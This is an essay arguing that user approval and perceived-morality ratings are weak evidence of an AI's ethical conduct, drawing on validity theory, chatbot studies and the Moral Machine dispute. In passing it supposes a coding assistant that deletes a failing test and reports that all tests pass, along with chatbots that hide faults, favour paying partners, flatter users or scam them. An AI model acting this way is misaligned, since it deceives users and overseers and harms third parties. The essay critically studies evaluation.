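# Why user approval ratings are weak evidence that an AI behaves ethically

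## What are approval ratings of an AI, and what are they taken to show?

An approval rating of an AI system is any score people give it based on their impression of it. It may be a thumbs-up, a satisfaction score, a vote for one chatbot over another, or a set of answers about how honest or principled the system seemed. Developers use these ratings to compare and improve their products, and researchers use them to study how people respond to machines. Some people also take a high rating as evidence that the system behaves ethically.

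In one study, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice from GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. On average, the raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to the Scientific American article *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the team's preprint concluded that LLMs had in some respects "achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Dillion, Mondal and colleagues gave the published version a more careful title, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The news site The Decoder reported that AI can match or even surpass human moral reasoning. These stronger conclusions are about the reasoning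 that produced the advice, but the raters had judged only the advice itself.

A study's design can also lead readers to mistake approval for ethical quality. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also compared a model with Appiah. They define the quality of advice as how useful raters find it, or which of two pieces raters prefer, and conclude that LLMs can give high-quality ethical advice. This follows from their definition, but most readers will take "high-quality ethical advice" to mean ethically good advice. A summary from their university, Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), describes people warming to AI advice once they see "how good it can be".

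### The kinds of rating

The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply is the crudest kind of rating. Nobody tells users what to judge, so a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, kind, or quick.

A satisfaction scale at least specifies what users are rating. Meincke and colleagues had some of their participants rate advice from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful). *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied chatbots that side too readily with their users. Participants rated the quality of the responses, how objective the responses "seemed", and how likely they were to use the model again, each out of seven.

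In a side-by-side vote, people compare two systems and pick the better one. Prolific, a company that supplies researchers with human participants and data, runs a benchmark of this sort called HUMAINE, in which users don't know which model they are talking to. VentureBeat reported that in a test with 26,000 users, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first for "trust, ethics and safety" 69% of the time across demographic groups, up from 16% for its predecessor. The 69% is how often the model ranked first, and a model can rank first without most users trusting it.

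People also find it hard to judge which model is more ethical. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the research paper on the benchmark, reports that 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, against 10% when people chose an overall winner. The conference version covers 21,352 participants and 27 models. Most conversations probably gave the models little occasion to behave well or badly, so people had a favourite but no view about its ethics. Any ranking on ethics therefore rests on the minority of comparisons where someone noticed a difference.

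Researchers can produce a perceived-morality score by using a questionnaire that asks about moral qualities by name. A common one is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (Ullman and Malle 2019, *MDMT*). Participants rate a robot, a person or another agent on 16 words and phrases, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). Eight of these concern capacity, such as "predictable" and "skilled". The other eight make up moral trust: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity, sincere, genuine, candid and authentic. The moral trust score is the average of those eight ratings. Participants can tick "Does Not Fit" for any item, so they don't have to make up a rating.

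A second version has 20 items and adds a benevolence group (benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill). *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all 20. Researchers often use only some of the items. In the chatbot experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants judged whether the model was moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it had integrity and goodwill.

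Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, explain that for the second version of the scale, 92 people sorted 41 trust-related terms into groups of their own choosing. The scale's five dimensions come from which terms people tended to group together. This is a sensible way to map the ordinary idea of trustworthiness, but it doesn't involve checking how any robot or chatbot behaves, so Malle and Ullman call the result a measure of *perceived* trustworthiness.

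The Perceived Moral Agency Scale, which J. Banks published in 2019, has ten items on two dimensions, morality and dependency. The morality items concern whether a machine can tell right from wrong and make moral judgements, by reasoning or intuition. The dependency items concern how far it merely follows its programming or its human controllers. *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of instruments for human-robot interaction research, gives Banks's definition of what the scale measures: people's attribution of agency or morality to a machine, "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality". Citing a high score on this scale as proof that a machine is moral contradicts that definition.

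### Performance, competence and conduct

Calling an AI "ethical" can mean several things. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, for whatever reason. Moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a plan for testing competence, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that a system can "perform well but not understand". Ethical conduct, which is broader than either, is what a system does across the situations it meets, including those its users cannot see.

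The definition of moral competence is open to dispute. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz divide it into five elements: a system of norms; a moral vocabulary; moral cognition and affect, which includes detecting violations and assigning blame; moral decision making and action; and moral communication, such as explaining or justifying one's actions. They say the list describes what ordinary people expect of one another and does not settle what "true" moral competence is. They also allow for partial competence, since an agent might judge well but decide badly. They point out that young children can spot many norm violations but still have trouble working norms into their own plans.

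Users who rate a conversation with a chatbot do not see the five elements equally well. Every reply shows the chatbot's vocabulary and communication, but users mostly cannot see its decisions and actions unless it is doing something on their behalf and they are watching.

Suppose the owner of a used car asks a chatbot whether to tell a buyer that the brakes are failing. The chatbot answers that the buyer has to know, because somebody could die. This is good moral performance, but whether it reflects moral competence depends on what produced the answer. The advice should change if the owner adds that a garage has since replaced the brakes, but not if the owner adds that it is Tuesday. A model that has only learned the usual reply to such questions might get either case wrong. Now suppose a dealer uses the same chatbot to write adverts, and it leaves out brake faults because adverts without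 them sell more cars. Its conduct is bad even though it advised the owner well, and the owner, who would happily have given it full marks, never sees the adverts.

Good answers to moral questions are a fairly natural sign of competence in a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that this inference is much less safe for LLMs, whose good answers may reproduce patterns in their training data. They add that when participants favor a model's moral answers over a human's, the finding is about how humans evaluate outputs and is not evidence that the model understands morality.

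### Construct, criterion and reliability

In measurement theory, a construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, so researchers must infer it from indicators. A criterion is an independent measure of that attribute, against which they can check a score. Reliability is the consistency of a score across items, raters or occasions, whether or not the score measures the intended attribute.

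A hospital that wants to know how skilled a surgeon is might ask the patients to rate the surgeon. Skill is the construct, and the ratings are the indicator. The ratings may be very reliable, with every patient giving much the same high score on every question, but the patients may all be responding to the surgeon's manner. To check whether the ratings reflect skill, the hospital needs a criterion, such as the surgeon's complication rate after operations of similar difficulty.

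Trust questionnaires have good reliability. In the first version of Malle and Ullman's scale, Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as people's answers to different items move together, is .81 for the ethical items and .79 for the sincere ones. But Malle and Ullman say that research on human-robot interaction largely lacks validated criteria to check such scales against. They do have evidence that their scale responds to the right sort of information. When participants learned something about an agent's kindness, the benevolence ratings moved more than the others. So the scale seems to register what people believe about an agent, but this doesn't show whether the belief is true.

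A criterion for ethical conduct would have to come from something other than users' impressions. One candidate is the *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, who ran ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations and had a separate model score the models' behaviour. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. Simulated conversations don't capture all of a model's conduct, and the automated judge matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But the scores measure behaviour and don't depend on how much anyone likes a model.

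### From rating to conduct

Someone who moves from a high rating to a claim about ethics relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Users report a favourable impression of the system.
2. Their impression reflects the behaviour they saw.
3. The behaviour they saw is typical of the system.
4. The system's typical behaviour is ethical.

Even treating a rating as only a report of someone's impression assumes that they have that impression, and many people may not. Malle and Ullman note that people answer "Does Not Fit" more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items, so some people decline to rate a machine's morals when they can. If a survey doesn't offer that option, the same people still give a number. Their answers must also be sincere and not reflect a habit of agreeing with whatever the questionnaire puts forward.

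Treating approval ratings as evidence of how an AI behaves assumes that little else affects them. In the experiments reported in Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. Length and typing errors also affected agreement. Because the bias about authorship works against AI, ratings can understate as well as overstate how ethically an AI behaves.

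People can rate a chatbot's morality without judging any particular behaviour. For *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, most of them students, with items adapted from Banks's scale. Respondents read sample dilemmas and imagined asking a chatbot about them, but no chatbot gave any advice. Most used chatbots at least a few times a week, so they had some experience to draw on. Those who found chatbots more likeable also rated them as more moral, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. The association is small, and a survey of this kind cannot establish causation.

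The claim that the observed behaviour is typical assumes that users see a fair sample of what the system does. They see only their own conversations, not what the system tells other people or does when it works unattended, and they may not know what their own conversation is for. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, a fraud in which the scammer builds up a relationship before making a request. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammer and were more likely to do what it asked. A trust rating taken halfway through would have been high, even though the fraud depended on that trust.

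Finally, concluding that an AI's typical behaviour is ethical because users approve of it assumes that they approve of the right things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, speaking to Scientific American about the comparison with Appiah, objected to treating the average of crowd workers' quick verdicts as more reliable than the columnist's considered judgement. Users may also notice a fault and still give good marks. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or with another person. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy than the human advisers but also more sycophantic, that is, more given to flattery and unwarranted agreement. And the people harmed by bad advice, such as the buyer of the car with failing brakes, are often not the ones rating it.

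These assumptions can all hold at once, and sometimes they will, but a rating does not show whether they do. A high approval rating, including a high perceived-morality score, is therefore weak evidence that an AI system's conduct is ethical. "Weak" means that the rating should change a reasonable belief only a little. For example, someone who thinks there is a one in two chance that a system treats third parties fairly should raise that estimate only slightly on hearing that its users adore it.

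User approval ratings are weak evidence that an AI behaves ethically, but they are strong evidence on other questions. They are the most direct way to learn whether people found a system useful or felt that it respected them. They can also reveal misconduct that users are in a position to see. If a hundred users call a chatbot dishonest because they caught it lying, that is good evidence that it lies. But users may call a chatbot honest either because it is or because they haven't caught it lying.

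## What must be shown before a rating counts as a measure of ethical behaviour?

Users who call a chatbot honest may be responding to its honesty or to something else about it. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. In the 1950s they developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the quality it is meant to measure.

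### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a construct gets its meaning from its connections with other things, at least some of them observable. They called these connections a nomological network. Anyone who says that a test measures anxiety is committed to predictions about who will score high, what will raise the scores and what will not affect them. Researchers validate the test by checking those predictions.

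In an imagined example from Cronbach and Meehl, students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.) This would make sense if the test measures anxiety, but ambitious students might also sweat at the news, so it could be measuring academic aspiration. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes aspiration an unlikely explanation. Together, these results make anxiety the best interpretation of the scores, though none of them would be enough alone.

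If a perceived-morality score measures ethical conduct, models that lie more often should score lower, even if their lies are pleasant to hear. A model's score should drop when users learn that it has cheated somebody else, and should stay the same when only the typeface of its interface changes. A high average score doesn't show whether any of these predictions hold.

Cronbach and Meehl also argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A model's morality score has the same fault if a developer can raise it by making the model's replies warmer without changing what the model does.

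Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test when someone wants to use it in practice. In a 2013 article in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, Michael Kane proposed that researchers should write out the argument that leads from people's responses to the conclusion, then evaluate each inference and assumption in it. This approach validates a particular interpretation or use of the scores, not the test itself, and more ambitious claims need more support.

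A decent sample of raters is nearly enough to support the modest claim that raters found a model's advice thoughtful. The claim that the model reasons about morality as well as an expert needs much more evidence, even if it rests on the same ratings. Kane adds that validating an interpretation of scores doesn't validate a use of them. A hospital might establish that its patients sincerely trust a chatbot and still have no good reason to let it advise them unsupervised.

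### Agreement between different methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned the idea of a network into something researchers can check in one table. Convergent evidence shows that different methods of measuring the same attribute agree, and discriminant evidence shows that measures of different attributes do not agree too closely. An honesty score that rises and falls with a score for good manners may be measuring manners or a general good impression instead of honesty.

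Campbell and Fiske start from the fact that every score depends on both the attribute being measured and the method used to measure it. They describe reliability as agreement between two very similar methods and validity as agreement between two very different ones. The good reliability of trust questionnaires is therefore weak evidence that they are valid. When the same person answers the items "ethical" and "principled" on the same page within a few seconds, the two answers come from almost the same method.

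In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates on several traits, and the classmates took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with ratings of courtesy and 0.78 with ratings of "school drive", but only 0.12 with honesty as measured by the test. The test's low reliability (0.38) would weaken any correlation with it, but the standard correction for unreliability in both measures raises the 0.12 only to about 0.22. The most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which the children had a general opinion of each classmate and gave similar marks for every trait.

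Ratings can be much better than this. Campbell and Fiske also analysed a study in which 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and were rated by teammates who had lived with them for six days. The two sets of ratings correlated 0.43 for "talkative" and 0.46 for "assertive", but only 0.21 for "conscientious" and −0.07 for "self-centered". The teammates aren't necessarily to blame for the low figures, since people may be poor judges of their own self-centredness. Still, the two sets agreed best on traits that other people can easily see or hear.

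Researchers still use this kind of table. Marsh and colleagues recently extended it with latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the underlying attributes are related after correcting for measurement error.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers study 200 chatbots. Users rate each one for morality and fluency. The researchers separately record how each chatbot behaves in staged situations, including how it treats people outside the conversation, and use a computer program to score its fluency. **All the numbers in this table are invented.** Those in brackets are reliabilities and the rest are correlations.

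| | Rated morality | Rated fluency | Observed conduct | Measured fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated morality | (0.96) | | | |
| Rated fluency | 0.75 | (0.96) | | |
| Observed conduct | 0.15 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Measured fluency | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | (0.95) |

If the morality ratings measured conduct, they should correlate well with observed conduct. That correlation is only 0.15, the lowest in the first column. The morality ratings correlate at 0.75 with users' own fluency ratings, and at 0.35 even with the computer's fluency score, which measures a different attribute by a different method. Campbell and Fiske thought it almost too obvious to state that a measure should agree better with another measure of the same attribute than with one that shares neither attribute nor method, but they found that published measures often failed this requirement.

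Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share. Here the morality ratings share 56% of their variance with rated fluency and 2% with observed conduct.

Observed conduct has a correlation of only 0.05 with measured fluency. This undercuts one possible defence of the ratings, that well-behaved chatbots really are more fluent because well-funded developers work on both. Noise in the conduct measure can't explain the result either, since correcting for unreliability raises the correlation of 0.15 only to about 0.17.

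A better defence of the morality ratings is that the staged situations tested the wrong things. Cronbach and Meehl accept that a prediction may fail because of a fault in the theory or the study, not the test. But this defence still leaves no evidence for the ratings, and it doesn't explain why they correlate so closely with fluency.

In the table, rated fluency correlates 0.55 with measured fluency, more than with anything else measured by a different method. The same users filling in the same questionnaire can therefore produce a usable measure of fluency and a bad measure of morality. Real chatbots may show a more favourable pattern, but researchers can only find out by measuring the chatbots' conduct separately.

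### Why more raters do not help

Approval studies of AI can be very large, and it is tempting to think that the mistakes of thousands of users cancel out. Some of them do. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of an average over *k* raters, where *r* is the reliability of a single rater:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Suppose *r* is 0.2, meaning one user's scores for the 200 chatbots correlate only 0.2 with another's. With 10 raters, *R* is 2/2.8, or 0.71. With 100 raters, it is 20/20.8, or 0.96. The average score from 100 raters can therefore be very stable even if they barely agree with one another.

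Averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. Suppose that a chatbot deserves a 4 out of 7 for honesty, that its friendly manner leads everyone to add 1.5 points, and that individual scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 raters will be about 5.5, give or take 0.2. With 10,000 raters, the margin shrinks to 0.02, but the average will still be about 1.5 points too high.

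The same thing happens in the invented table, where each morality rating is an average over 100 raters. Averaging over an unlimited number of similar raters would raise the ratings' correlation with observed conduct from 0.150 to 0.153.

Using more varied raters may help even when adding more raters of the same sort does not. If half of them like a friendly manner and half distrust it, their biases will partly cancel, but even a varied group cannot correct for something that none of its members saw.

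### What ratings leave out and what they let in

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that the many kinds of validity psychologists had distinguished are all parts of one judgement about how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score. He named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct, the quality it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also reflect things unrelated to the construct. Messick thought that all assessments have both problems to some degree, so we need to know how badly they affect user ratings.

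Ratings most obviously underrepresent ethical conduct toward third parties, such as the buyer of the car with failing brakes, because nobody asks them for a rating. Surveying them would help, but they may not know that anyone has wronged them. If a landlord has a chatbot write a letter threatening a tenant with an illegal eviction, the tenant might believe the threat and rate the letter as clear and professional.

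Other conduct is hidden even from the user. A coding assistant might delete a test that its program fails and then report that all tests pass. A travel assistant might favour hotels that pay its developer. Users who never find out will rate these systems on their politeness and speed. Adding a question about the hidden conduct, such as "Does this assistant act with integrity when nobody is checking?", doesn't help, because users still have no evidence about it.

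Some of the most important conduct is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. If the endangered user rates it 1 out of 7 and everyone else rates it 6, its average is 5.9995. A company comparing averages would not notice the difference between this chatbot and one that averages 6, although at a million conversations a day it would endanger a hundred people.

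The ratings may partly reflect things irrelevant to ethical behaviour, such as the chatbot's tone, how far it agrees with the user, and the length of its answers. Messick calls this kind of irrelevant variance "excess reliable variance". If most users prefer a warm reply, their shared preference makes the ratings more consistent, and this added reliability can make the questionnaire look like a better measure.

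What counts as irrelevant is not always clear. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader ability that includes communication. Tone raises a similar difficulty for ethics. Speaking gently to someone who has just been bereaved is part of treating them well, so a rating influenced by gentleness partly reflects conduct. It is harder to make that case for the length of a response. Agreeing with the user is a fault or a virtue depending on whether the user is right, which the rating doesn't record.

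### Does the conduct cause the score?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) offer a simpler view, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They think other theories of validity focus too much on meaning and correlation and too little on existence and causation.

The two approaches can disagree about user ratings. Suppose the developers who train their models most carefully also hire the best writers to polish the replies. Morality ratings would then correlate with good conduct even if users were responding only to the polish. This correlation would count as convergent evidence, though a thorough researcher would also look for rival explanations. On Borsboom and colleagues' view, the ratings are invalid because the conduct doesn't cause them. The difference matters in practice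 because if a careless developer hired the same writers, its ratings would rise too, and the correlation would break down.

Their view also makes hidden conduct a more serious problem. What a chatbot does to a stranger cannot directly affect the rating of a user who never hears about it. The two might still be connected indirectly, if the same disposition produced the chatbot's behaviour towards both the user and the stranger. We often assume something like this about people, for example that a man who is scrupulous with his friends is probably fairly scrupulous with his customers.

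But the assumption has to be true of the system being rated, and a chatbot's good manners towards its user might have little to do with how it treats anyone else. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, points out that no device can measure a trait that doesn't exist. If a model has no general honesty, only separate habits for different situations, a single honesty score has nothing to measure, though researchers could still measure each habit.

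Borsboom and colleagues set a hard standard, and ethical conduct may not be an attribute in their sense, since it is a pattern of behaviour judged against norms. An experimenter can still apply the practical lesson without settling this, by changing what a model does while keeping its style the same and seeing whether the ratings change.

### Validity in AI evaluation

AI researchers have recently begun to apply validity theory to their tests. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, often in work on alignment, where benchmarks measure qualities such as "harmlessness". A benchmark that replaces user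 ratings therefore still needs to be validated.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on AI agents, asks whether an evaluation covers the whole construct or "only an easily measurable subset". User satisfaction is among the easiest things to measure in AI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents construct validity as a way out of what it calls an evaluation crisis, provided that researchers apply measurement theory's formal models to their results, not just its vocabulary.

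Researchers need to revalidate questionnaires written for people before using them to assess AI. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) considers models that fill in personality scales. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but plausible answers don't show that a scale validated on people is also valid for models. With approval ratings, a person fills in the form, but they are rating a chatbot instead of another person. Even if "sincere" predicts certain behaviour when people describe a colleague that way, researchers still have to check that it predicts the same behaviour when people describe a chatbot that way.

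Until someone has shown that a rating measures ethical behaviour, a modest label is safer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to name a score after the behaviour they measured, and to use the ordinary human term only if they have shown that the measurement is equivalent. By this rule, the average answer to "How honest was the assistant?" should be labelled as how honest users found the assistant. Labelling it "honesty" on a chart would imply, without evidence, that it measures how honest the assistant was.

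Psychologists often fail to meet these standards themselves. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. An unvalidated personality test is also weak evidence, so it is fair to demand validation of chatbot ratings, and the popularity of such tests doesn't make the ratings any stronger.

### If nobody agrees what ethics is

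A more serious objection is that validation needs something to check the ratings against, and people disagree about what ethical behaviour is. Ethics has no equivalent of the surgeon's complication rate. If that is right, a critic cannot show that users are wrong, and their approval may be as good a guide as any.

Construct validity was designed for cases without an accepted criterion. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale of attitudes to the church, which its makers checked by comparing churchgoers with people who did not attend. Churchgoing is an imperfect sign of a favourable attitude, since some people go to please their parents. But if churchgoers had scored no higher than anyone else, that would still have cast serious doubt on the scale.

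Not deceiving the user can serve the same purpose for ethics. Ethical conduct involves much more than this, and deception may be justified in unusual cases. But a utilitarian, a Kantian and most people with no moral theory would agree that a chatbot shouldn't invent a refund policy to close a sale. If chatbots that do this get the same morality ratings as chatbots that don't, the ratings fail to measure something that nearly everyone counts as part of ethics. Relatedly, Bean and colleagues suggest that when researchers can't agree on how to define a contested concept, they can at least say what it excludes.

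This works only where people agree on what counts as ethical behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl note that if one person counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one that a test of aggression is valid and the other that it isn't. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should help a patient plan an assisted death will also disagree about what a good rating system would reward. In such a case, a researcher has to state a definition of ethical behaviour and accept that people who reject it can reject the validation too.

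Economists have long had to judge answers that they cannot mark as right or wrong. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) used their methods to test six models as advisers to a household voting on cleaner water. Nobody knows exactly what cleaner water is worth, but support for it should fall as the tax to pay for it rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every such test that Alexander and Kling could score, yet they valued the water at roughly four and six times the average human figure. Passing the tests showed that their answers were coherent, but not that they were correct.

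Researchers could test approval ratings in the same way. They can predict that a chatbot's honesty score should fall after its users learn that it lied to them, even without knowing what score it deserves. A rating that passes this test might still fail to reflect anything the chatbot does to other people, so partial tests like this one are better at showing that a measure is bad than at confirming that it is good.

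The best case for ratings may be that every measure has to start somewhere, and users' impressions could be the starting point for measuring ethical conduct. Cronbach and Meehl point out that thermometers were first checked against people's sense of hot and cold, which is very fallible. But scientists now trust the thermometer over touch because its readings fitted facts that did not depend on anyone's touch, such as the steady melting points of substances.

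## What did the Moral Machine dispute show about counting people's moral preferences?

Researchers can ask people directly what a machine ought to do, instead of asking users how a system seemed to them. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions about how a self-driving car should crash. Its critics mostly accepted that the dataset was impressive, but they disagreed with the paper, and with each other, about what anyone could conclude from it.

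### The experiment

The Moral Machine was a website that opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. Visitors saw a picture of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they preferred. In their supplementary material, Awad and colleagues list the 20 possible victims, including a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a criminal, two doctors, a dog and a cat.

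Each session had 13 crashes. Twelve tested six preferences, with two crashes for each: between humans and pets, more lives and fewer, young and old, women and men, fit and large people, and people of higher and lower social status. The remaining crash was completely random. In a gender scenario, each woman on one side had a male counterpart on the other, so a female athlete faced a male athlete. In a scenario about numbers, the larger group had the same characters as the smaller one plus at least one more. The software also randomly chose which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The design allowed about 26 million scenarios.

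Because the software varied all these things independently, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others, a method called conjoint analysis. Each effect is a difference between two probabilities. For age it is:

P(young spared) − P(old spared) = 0.49

One side had to die, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They must be about 0.745 and 0.255, so visitors spared the young in roughly three out of four such choices.

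*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The largest were for sparing humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). Pedestrians crossing legally had an advantage of 0.35 over jaywalkers, and executives had the same advantage over homeless people. The preferences for fit people (0.16), women (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and staying on course (0.06) were much weaker. An effect of 0.12 means visitors spared the women 56% of the time.

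The decisions came from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster included Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster. People in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality tended to favour executives over homeless people more strongly.

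The visitors chose to take part, and most were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. This is an obvious weakness, but it may not have affected the results much, and the wording of the question mattered far more. Among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves, age, gender, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their choices. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the American population, the order of the effects hardly changed.

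### Adding a third answer

People using the website could not say that the car should ignore a person's age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the missing option had produced some of the preferences recorded there. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half chose between two options for each attribute, such as programming cars to kill elderly people and save children, or the reverse. The rest could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally.

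The table compares the answers. The Moral Machine figures are shares of decisions, calculated from the effects above, and the other figures are shares of people.

| Question | Save the young | Save women | Save more lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, two outcomes | 75% | 56% | 76% |
| First survey, two options | 96% | 88% | over 99% |
| First survey, "treat equally" added | 22% | 2% at most | 60% |
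| Second survey, third option reworded | 39% | 7% at most | 82% |

Even the two forced-choice versions produced different results. The survey's question about men and women gave respondents no other information, and 88% chose to spare women. On the website, people could also see who was crossing legally and whether the car would have to swerve, and the preference for women almost disappeared. When people could choose equal treatment for men and women, 97.9% did.

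Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured the new option. The other two options mentioned killing, but the new one used the phrase "treat equally", which sounded harmless even though the car would still kill somebody. It could have been described just as accurately as the car killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in their second survey, of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for ignoring age was 61%, down from 77% in the first survey. The different sample may explain some of the drop, but the wording probably mattered too. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was an exception among the personal features, since 53.1% wanted to spare law-abiding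 pedestrians over lawbreakers.

Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors to the website could have expressed a belief in equality through their choices. Someone who thought age was irrelevant could have decided every case on other grounds, for example by always letting the car stay on course. If millions had done so, the age effect would have been close to zero. This is a fair point, although that is a lot to expect of people clicking through an online game.

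They also had evidence from sliders that visitors could adjust after finishing a session. One slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors could set it in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. But each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves.

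Visitors' clicks in the crash scenarios favoured executives over homeless people, and this was the fourth or fifth largest effect. But when visitors set the slider for social status, they most often chose equality. Awad and colleagues concluded that the clicks may show an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy with a car programmed to act on it.

Bigman and Gray haven't necessarily found what people really want either. Paulo and colleagues point out that "treat equally" could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random. A car that tossed a coin would kill the larger group about half the time, and almost nobody says they want to save fewer people. Yet nearly 40% of respondents in the first survey chose "treat equally" when asked about saving many lives or few, and they can't all have thought through what that would involve.

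A majority preferred saving more lives in all four versions of the question, which is good evidence that people hold this preference. Most people favored the young only when they couldn't choose to treat young and old equally.

### A crash and a policy

Even a reliable preference about one crash may be a poor guide to programming a car. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) rejected that use of the results outright in a letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

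One difficulty is that the Moral Machine's scenarios involved no uncertainty about who would die. Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, ask what a car should do if one manoeuvre has a 10% chance of killing a child and another has a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If the aim is to minimise expected harm, the car should endanger the child only if the child's death would be less than five times as bad as the pensioner's. The Moral Machine's results don't show whether people think it is. Visitors spared the young 75% of the time, but they may have thought a child's death slightly worse or ten times worse.

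Many people also complain that such crashes hardly ever happen. Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine's designers, replied in an interview with Inside Science that a car's exact position on the road seldom poses a dilemma, but over millions or billions of journeys it will affect whether more cyclists or more passengers die. He calls this the "statistical trolley problem". It is a good reason to think the trade-offs are real. But it also makes Lazar and Klein's objection more pressing, because engineers would be trading off many tiny risks, while visitors to the website chose only between certain deaths.

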